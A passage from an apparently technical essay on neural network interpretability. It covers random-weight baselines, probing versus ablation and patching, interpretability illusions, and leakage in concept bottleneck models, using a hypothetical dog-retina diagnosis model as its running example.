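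The control had the highest entropy of all, but its latents made no sense, so high entropy alone is not enough to show that features are abstract. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model differed from its untrained version in that some of its latents had both high entropy and a high labelling score. This is evidence that training produces more abstract features, and reporting only the average labelling score hides it. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and do not claim that it measures abstractness directly. They also do not claim that dictionaries from trained models contain nothing learned.

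Two earlier results seem to conflict with this. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken, Templeton and others found in 2023 that labelling scores differed clearly between trained and random single-layer transformers. In 2024, a group studying transformers trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

The first result is consistent with the low scores of random versions of the smallest Pythia model. Heap and colleagues suggest that the second reflects a difference between language and chess. A particular word is rare and usually has a similar meaning wherever it appears, so a latent that detects the word already looks meaningful. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and they depend on the arrangement of several pieces. If this is right, the random baseline is highest where individual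 parts of the input are already meaningful on their own.

### How structure gets through random layers

There is a simple mathematical reason why a random layer need not destroy sparse features. Suppose that an input *x* is a sum of a few directions from a large set, plus some noise:

x = Dz + ε,

where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

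Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few entries of *z* are active as before, even though the network has not been trained. Only the directions have changed, from the columns of *D* to those of *WD*, and we can search for the new ones by training a dictionary on *Wx*.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks that included one. Artificial inputs built from sparse features still looked sparse after passing through. But Gaussian noise came out looking almost as sparse, which suggests that random networks can add apparent structure as well as preserve it. The noise control scored near chance, suggesting that preserving structure matters more for labels than adding it, but that control used trained layers. Heap and colleagues leave the question open.

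### Colour before class

Image networks show a similar pattern. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the test that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to people. Their program picks whichever of two new images is more similar to images that excite the unit. They measured similarity in three ways: by average colour, by a score designed to match human perception, and by whether the images share a class label.

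They applied this to an early part of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested single units and directions found by clustering similar activations. The clusters were easier to predict than the units, but the gap was the same in an untrained copy of the network. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that training had stored features across several units.

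Training did change what the features responded to. Colour was a good guide to what activated a unit or cluster in the untrained network, but the class label was a better guide in the trained one. This may be why LaViSE, whose labels are mostly names of things, recovered so little from an untrained network. A test that counts colours as concepts scores an untrained network much higher than a test that looks for objects does.

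The evidence is limited because there were only ten classes and the judge was a program. Even in early layers, its perceptual score agreed only moderately with people's choices (an AUC of up to 0.71). But the distinction is useful for the dog-retina model. A random backbone could easily have a legible unit for one camera's colour cast, so a unit that responded to folds of any colour would be better evidence for pre-training.

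### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. Some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and several worse ones. Its opening example is a BERT language model with random weights. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some combinations of layer and direction passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, as many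 would by chance alone. The experimenters left out the correction for multiple comparisons to mimic the salmon study.

A probe trained on the random model's activations predicted sentiment better than chance. This is not surprising, because a random model still gives each word its own vector. The average over a sentence therefore partly records which words were in it, and a word like "terrible" is a good clue to sentiment. The probe can decode sentiment from this record even though the network did not compute it.

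The paper replaces the usual comparison with guessing by a comparison with many random networks. If *B* random networks give scores T₁ to T_B, and the trained network scores T, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In the invented retina example, the 80% result would have that p-value only if none of the 20 random backbones reached 80%.

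The paper applies this test to three probes, each with 100 random networks. The sentiment probe did far better than guessing on every layer of the pre-trained BERT, but not significantly better than on the random models at any layer. The later layers trended toward a significant difference, and a probe on averaged activations from 1,000 sentences may miss much of what BERT represents. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the random models.

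The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The null model kept the learned embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones at first, but clearly better by the end of the network. Because the random layers scramble some of the information in the embeddings, comparing against them is too generous to the trained network, so a careful report would also give the score for the embeddings alone.

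*The Dead Salmons* sorts failures of interpretation into four kinds:

1. *Estimation error*: the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or comes from testing many possibilities without a correction.
2. *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly.
3. *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, someone shows that a property is decodable and claims that the network computes it.

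The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Standard statistics can address the estimation error, and null models can address much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and says it also affects causal methods. For example, Gairola and colleagues compared two heads that made identical predictions but had very different heat maps, and testing more random networks would not show which map to believe.

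Random weights are only one of the paper's null models. The right-hand column of this table lists the conclusion to draw if the null model does as well as the trained network.

| Null model | Conclusion if it does as well |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The result needs no training |
| Layers random, embeddings kept | The embeddings already contain the property |
| One block random | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
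| Activations rotated at random | The result does not depend on single units |
| Partly trained network | Later training added nothing to the result |
| Labels shuffled | The method can fit anything |

The right control depends on the claim. Rotation is a good null for labels on units, and Network Dissection passed it, but it cannot test a linear probe. Shuffled labels, like the control tasks for probes, measure how much the probe can memorise. Several of these controls need little compute even for large models, because they don't require retraining the network.

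### Why a pass is not enough

Anyone who claims that pre-training gave a network a feature needs to repeat the reading on an untrained network, because the feature might come from the input or the architecture instead. This tests only that claim, and a reading that fails can still describe the activations accurately. For example, parts of speech can be decoded from BERT's early layers, even though those layers did no better than random ones at this task. A user who only wants an accurate probe may not care where the information came from.

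*The Dead Salmons* calls passing this test "a low bar". A pass shows that training made a difference, but the label may still be wrong. In the retina example, the 12 extra points could come from trained features that recognise the clinic's camera better than random features do, and the probe would still appear to detect folds. Even a method that returns noise can pass a test that only checks whether a heat map changes.

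Passing this test also does not show that the model uses the feature. Even if the pre-trained backbone represents folds much better than a random one, the head may not use them.

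## Intervening to see whether the model uses the feature

A frozen backbone keeps all its ImageNet features, whether or not the new head uses them. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output. Such experiments have confirmed some labels quite convincingly. But the output can change for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works, and it can stay the same even when the feature matters.

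### Decoding a property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks represent properties that are useless for their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on the same number of pairs in which tense varied. Then they trained probes on both kinds of network to tell past from present in new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for whether the object was.

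The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the four network designs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The rule that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so it probably misclassified some present-tense sentences. These errors are unlikely to explain why the two columns are almost equal.

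Ravichander and colleagues trained networks that started with word vectors learned from other text. When they replaced these with random vectors before training, a probe's accuracy at predicting tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, so about two thirds of its margin over guessing depended on the pre-trained vectors. A probe on a transferred network may therefore largely measure information the network started with.

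Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can decode even pure noise. In an artificial task, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance, though it was useless for the task. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information. A large backbone trained for something else is therefore likely to contain properties that are decodable but unused.

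### Removing, swapping and adding

There are three common ways to intervene on a feature.

**Ablation** removes it. For a single unit, one sets the activation to zero, or to its average, on every input and lets the rest of the network run as usual. For a direction *w* of length 1, the amount of it in an activation vector *x* is w · x, so one subtracts that amount:

x′ = x − (w · x)w.

Take x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

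x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The removal leaves nothing along *w*, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Its effect on the score depends on the head. A head with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 2 before the removal and 0.8 after it, while a head with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives 1 both times. A probe could decode the feature equally well with either head, but only the first head uses it.

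**Patching** swaps in the value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activations with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

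To patch only a direction, one replaces the amount of *w* in the second input's activations, x_B, with the amount in the first's, x_A:

x_B′ = x_B + (w · x_A − w · x_B)w.

**Steering** adds a multiple *t* of the direction *w* to the activations, x′ = x + tw, to test whether the direction can change the output as its label predicts. If *t* is large, however, the activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce, and an effect then gives little evidence of how the model makes ordinary decisions.

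The replacement value in an ablation also affects the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing a unit's activation with its average damaged their image networks more than replacing it with zero. Because almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy, an ablation needs to be compared with ablations of random units or directions.

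### Removing grammar from BERT

A network may store a property along many directions, so removing one is often not enough. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed them repeatedly from the language model BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that nothing remains along the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probe is within one point of always guessing the commonest label.
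4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
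|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it only in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal (0.085, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase results show that a property can be easy to decode from a layer without being used there.

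Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical dependencies, but this experiment supports that only weakly. BERT's activation vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, both kinds of removal lowered its accuracy to 4.7%.

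The result for the 12 parts of speech is much stronger, and few interpretations of a pre-trained network have passed such a thorough test. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. BERT also predicted the wrong kind of word more often, as expected of a model without this information. For example, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". Of 12,700 places that needed a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it filled 200 with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 after it. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered.

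Probing and removal also gave different results by layer. With the word hidden, parts of speech were easiest to decode towards the end of the network, but removing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Someone who chose a layer by probe accuracy could miss one where removal does more damage.

### Bed units and bedrooms

For image networks, the obvious test is to remove units that respond mainly to one class and see whether accuracy falls more than for other units. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's class selectivity as

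(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The score is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured the change in the network's loss. For handwritten digits, a unit's class selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could be misleading. However, they had tested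 selectivity for classes, and acknowledged that units selective for features such as beds or wheels might behave differently.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018) replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the effect of removing a unit. They removed a unit for beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Losing 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

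Removing a unit will always seem to damage some class if one looks for the worst-affected of 365. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from a rotated copy of the layer, which damaged individual classes less than removing units did. They also tested whether a unit's labels predict the damage. A simple classifier given each unit's overlap scores from Network Dissection correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 39% of the units in networks it had not been trained on, far better than chance with 365 classes.

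So the bed unit is interpretable and the network uses it, since removing it hurts performance on the classes you would expect from its label. But this network was performing the task it had been trained on from the start, so the result does not show that a new head would use the unit after transfer.

### Other parts can compensate

Suppose two units respond to retinal folds, and a later layer takes the larger of their activations. If both activations are 3, removing either unit leaves the result at 3. A researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would bring the result to 0.

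Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Makelov and colleagues cite a study of language models in which experimenters removed one part and later parts that had been inactive took over. Elazar and colleagues found that removed information could also return. When they removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers could rebuild the property from what was left.

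*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a follow-up to the dispute about selective units, describes two further complications. It cites an earlier study in which removing a class-selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, and the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit responded to. Ablation also applies only to the finished network, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units during training.

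An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. Removing units in groups is a better test. Zhou and colleagues identified the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, then removed them one after another. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

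### Patching through a dormant pathway

Interventions can also make an unused direction look important. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, *x*, to its output. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has a weight of zero, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

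Patching along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0), with the value from an input of 5 put into a run with an input of 1, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. Concluding that the network stores the input along *v* would be a mistake, because no real input activates the second unit. The patch used the variation in the first unit to switch on a *dormant* pathway through the second. Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake either, since removing *v* when the input is 5 gives (2.5, −2.5, 5) and an output of 0, as if the network had lost its input.

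Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model. The model reads a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then has John handing something to an unnamed person, and it has to supply the missing last word, "Mary". They optimised a direction for its effect on the output and found one that seemed to encode the order of the names. It was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. To check for the illusion, they split a direction into the part that the next layer's weights cancel out and the part that those weights pass on. If patching only the second part has much less effect than patching the whole direction, the direction is suspect.

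They also found a genuine case. In the running total to which each layer of GPT-2 adds its output, a single direction encoded the position of the names, and further experiments on how the model uses that direction supported the result. They recommend gathering such evidence for any direction found by patching.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the direction (0, 0, 1) is the third unit, which produces the output on its own. Patching it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. The part of this direction that the output weights pass on is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching that alone gives only 1.8, so by this check the third unit would be an illusion.

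That number depends on whether one rescales the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1, to length 1 before patching. If one does, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would increase the loss, but the arithmetic gives no loss. With rescaling, the misleading direction *v* passes too, because its second part points the same way. So in this network the check fails to separate the good direction from the bad one, with or without rescaling.

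Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching a direction in the suspect layers gave the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the scores of the two names, but those scores can shift without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues also would not call such directions illusions, because they show how the network can compute. That usage is reasonable, but someone explaining a particular diagnosis needs to know what the network did with that photograph, so a pathway that no photograph activates does not belong in the explanation.

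### Several explanations can pass

Even a sound intervention may leave more than one explanation possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. More than one subset of a network's parts could reproduce its behaviour, and a single subset could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of directions.

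In larger networks, researchers often test a proposed algorithm by matching each of its variables to some function of the activations, patching that function, and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the matching functions can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Passing the test is then not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which avoids this result but assumes that the network stores its features linearly.

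To test a claim about one feature, it probably helps to fix the direction from labelled examples before intervening, rather than search for the direction that changes the output most. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways in a network could each produce the same behaviour.

### Choosing sparse features to change

The same problem arises with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which people often select by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, and then steer or remove to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that such scores generally can't determine what effect steering or removing a latent will have. In one simple example, two units always have the same activation and the output copies the second. A probe on the first unit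 predicts the output perfectly, but changing that unit doesn't affect the output. Testing more ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal this, because the two units never differ on them.

Guo and colleagues give an example from a real model, Gemma-2-9B. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that ranked first on a score of this kind barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how common the problem is.

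The main experiments cover four language models, each with one dictionary, and up to eleven tasks. They compare two predictions of what removing a latent would do. One comes from a linear probe fitted to the model's activations and outputs, and the other from the gradient multiplied by the change that the removal makes to the activations. Where removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

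The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It often predicted no change because it read only the last position in the text, and many of the selected latents were active only at earlier positions. But the probe also greatly overestimated the size of the effects. For latents selected by a standard importance score, the median steering effect estimated from the gradient was only 3–5% of what the probe implied. Removing sets of latents chosen by gradient also had a larger effect on new prompts than removing sets chosen by correlation or by probe weights.

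A gradient describes the effect of small changes. Guo and colleagues found that it still predicted the effect of steering fairly well when they steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, but for most latents it failed at five times that amount. Using the gradient to decide which latents to test takes little compute, but researchers still need to measure the effect of large changes directly.

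### Testing for folds in the retina model

In the dog-retina model, the head is a weighted sum, so some of this is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the head's weights and *w* the direction for folds, estimated from photographs taken at the same clinic so that the camera plays as little part as possible. Setting every photograph to *m*, the average amount of *w* in photographs without a fold, changes the head's sum by

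−(w · a − m)(u · w).

If the head uses folds as a sign of detachment, the intervention should clearly lower the probability for new dogs with folds and make little difference on average for dogs without them. The results for the two groups should be reported separately, because an average over all the dogs could hide the effect, as it did for bedrooms.

Random directions are a weak comparison, because in a space of 2,048 units they are almost unrelated to *u*, and removing one will hardly affect the diagnosis. The direction that separates two cameras is a stricter comparison. If removing it lowers the probability for the same dogs just as much, the researcher should suspect that *w* still contains some of the camera's effect, and repeat the test on pairs of photographs from one camera.

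## Building a readable decision on pre-trained features

All the methods so far examine a finished network to find out what it does. Another option is to change the network so that a person can follow at least the last steps of its decision. Several designs do this while keeping a pre-trained backbone, because training a new one is expensive. Each makes part of the decision easier to check, but none makes it easy to see how the backbone turns pixels into features.

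### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should avoid black boxes for decisions such as bail or medical diagnosis, even when they come with an explanation. She mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model reproduced everything the first computes, it would equal the first, and nobody would need the original. A simpler model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

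An explanation can closely match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so an imitation that uses race could make nearly the same predictions. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica were misled this way about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. They fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

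She objects that heat maps leave out too much. In her example, the maps showing why an image might contain a Siberian husky and why it might contain a transverse flute look essentially the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models, at least for data whose variables already have a meaning, though many people accept black boxes because they expect higher accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts arrests about as well. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes banning black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable models alongside that of their black boxes.

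Rudin acknowledges that photographs are a harder case. Unlike a person's age, a pixel doesn't mean anything on its own, so an earlier calculation has to produce the meaningful variables. She considers a model interpretable if someone has constrained its form to make it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. Interpretability in this sense is a matter of degree, and it doesn't require that a person can follow every step.

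### What her critics defend

The argument about fidelity is strongest against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It doesn't apply to a measured fact about one decision, such as "removing this direction lowers this dog's probability of detachment from 0.9 to 0.6", because such a fact is incomplete but not an approximation.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also supports approximations, and argues that they can improve users' functional understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Researchers would have to test the claim about accuracy for each tool, since a misleading explanation could also make a team less accurate. The claim about justification is more puzzling, because a clinician who relies on an unfaithful explanation may be giving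 reasons that had no part in the model's output.

Zerilli defends a similar view in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that an explanation can be enough to judge whether a decision was justified even if it does not follow the system's inner logic. He says it should resemble the explanations people give for their own actions and let users track how the system behaves. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations can produce new hypotheses in science, as long as researchers acknowledge that they are approximate and test them rigorously.

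These replies are most convincing where somebody can check the result by other means, as in a laboratory. They help less with the dog-retina model. If a vet has only the photograph, and the model's diagnosis may depend on the camera, a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model's reasoning could make a bad diagnosis more convincing. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, in *AI & Society*, ask what to do if post-hoc methods don't work and interpretable models don't scale. The designs below are attempts to avoid having to choose between the two.

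### Visible weights are not enough

The retina model's head looks like the kind of model Rudin recommends because it is linear and anyone can see how much each channel added to the score. But there are 2,048 channels, and she cites evidence that people can handle about seven things at once. Even a short list would not help much if the entries had no meaning. "Channel 1,307 contributed 0.4" correctly describes the calculation, but a vet can't compare it with the photograph. The head therefore lacks what Lipton called decomposability.

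In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that a very small head does not solve this. They start with a network called QPM, in which each class has at most five features and every weight is 0 or 1. The score for a western gull is the sum of five numbers. But when they trained QPM on a mixture of bird and car photographs, some features responded to both. A person could follow the addition and still not know whether a high number came from something typical of gulls or of cars.

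To separate the meanings, they took the images that activated a feature and grouped them by which units in the network were active. They then connected each class only to the groups it belonged to. Every feature that had mixed birds and cars split cleanly into the two, though birds and cars are easy to tell apart. The new model also did better at a practical task, giving a short list of classes that includes the right one at least 88% of the time. On ImageNet, its lists were on average 66% as long as QPM's. Somebody still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

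### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* has named inputs to its last layer. The backbone and an extra layer first turn the image into scores *c₁*, *c₂* and so on, one for each concept on a list, such as "fold" or "haemorrhage". A simple final layer then predicts the label from those scores alone:

score for class *k* = Σⱼ wₖⱼcⱼ.

Training uses images that people have marked with the concepts as well as the label. One can train the concept scores first and the final layer afterwards, or train everything jointly with a loss that penalises errors in both the concepts and the label. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) write in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that, for most complex tasks, people start from a pre-trained network and fine-tune it.

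This improves on an ordinary head because a vet who reads "fold: present" can check the photograph, correct the score if they disagree, and see whether the diagnosis changes. The vet can't make that kind of correction to an unlabelled feature such as channel 1,307.

The main failure is *leakage*, which happens when a concept score carries information that its name does not mention. Suppose "fold" is the only concept, and four new photographs all show a fold. Two of the dogs have a detached retina and two do not. A score that could only be 0 or 1 would be 1 for all four, and no final layer could separate the dogs. But the scores are usually soft. Say the model gives 0.95 to the two detached retinas and 0.81 to the two healthy ones, and the final layer computes

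p = σ(50 × (c − 0.88)).

The probability of detachment is then σ(3.5) = 0.97 for the first pair and σ(−3.5) = 0.03 for the second. All four diagnoses are right. The concept predictions are also all right if any score above 0.5 counts as "present". But all the dogs have a fold, so its presence cannot explain why their diagnoses differ. The difference between 0.95 and 0.81 must reflect something else, perhaps the colour cast of a camera.

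Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, because confirming what the model already predicted can reverse the diagnosis. If a vet looks at one of the healthy dogs, agrees that there is a fold and changes the model's 0.81 to 1, the probability of detachment jumps from 0.03 to 0.998.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

Few datasets have concept labels, so some researchers get them from models trained on both images and text. The user writes a list of concepts or generates one with a language model. A model such as CLIP then scores how well each concept matches each training image, or another model detects whether and where each concept appears. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

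Debole and colleagues compared these machine-made labels with human ones. On photographs of birds, the model Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrity faces, the best labeller, LLaVA, had a precision of only 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On simple computer-generated objects, the best precision was 0.32, possibly because the labellers had been trained on different kinds of images.

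They then trained several bottlenecks on each dataset, all with the same list of concepts. To measure leakage, they ordered the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They predicted the label from the first concept, then the first two, and so on, once with the model's concept scores and once with the human concept labels. If the model's scores for nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the human concept labels do, those scores must contain extra information. The final measure runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for faces, where the task was to predict the person's gender from 39 other attributes.

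| Model | Source of concept labels | Label score (F1) | Concept score (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The models with machine-made labels predicted gender at least as well as the standard model, although their concepts were much worse. (Guessing should give an AUC of 0.5, so the scores below that are hard to interpret on their own. Comparing the models is more informative.) Human labels did not prevent leakage either.

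On the birds, leakage was 0.10 for the standard bottleneck and at most 0.02 for the others. The dataset may explain these low values. In the version of the bird data that most researchers use, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. The human labels can therefore identify the species almost by themselves, which leaves little room for a model's scores to do better.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

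Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the CUB dataset in detail in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. CUB, the standard visual benchmark for concept bottlenecks, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph originally had one annotator. Researchers later took a majority vote of the annotations for each species and applied the result to all its photographs, including those where the relevant part of the bird is not visible.

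Labels of what is visible in each image agree with the voted labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that predicted only what is visible would therefore score about 82% on the voted labels. Concept bottlenecks score about 95%, so they must be predicting what is typical of the species.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the original annotations, without any images. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. A standard bottleneck trained on the voted labels reached 73%, and a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, reached 77%. The annotations are noisy and leave out a lot that a photograph shows, so a model that relied only on the named concepts could still score above 37.5%. But the gap is too large to assume, without checking, that all of the accuracy comes from those concepts.

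The embedding model predicted the species partly from information that was not in its concept scores. When the researchers used the scores alone, accuracy fell from 77% to 70%, or from 68% to 52% with the original labels. The missing information was in the vectors, which a user who reads the scores does not see.

The concept scores also contained information about the species from elsewhere in the picture. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues used backbones called BagNets, in which each feature depends only on a small square of the image. The last column of the table shows how often a linear probe on the scores predicted the right species.

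| Backbone | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Some of the lost accuracy was legitimate, since some concepts, such as the bird's shape, need more than a small patch, and the backbones also differ in other ways. But between the first two rows, concept accuracy fell by only five points, while species accuracy fell by 29. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores evidently had little to do with the concepts the scores were named after.

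Small patches also made it possible to check where each score came from. With the voted labels, the highest activation for a concept about the head was near the head 80% of the time, but for concepts about the body it was near the body only 18% of the time. The model was often using the head to predict the colour of the wings or tail. It can get the voted labels right this way because the head identifies the species, which determines all the labels. Training on the original annotations raised the figure for the body to 46%, though tails and legs stayed below 10%.

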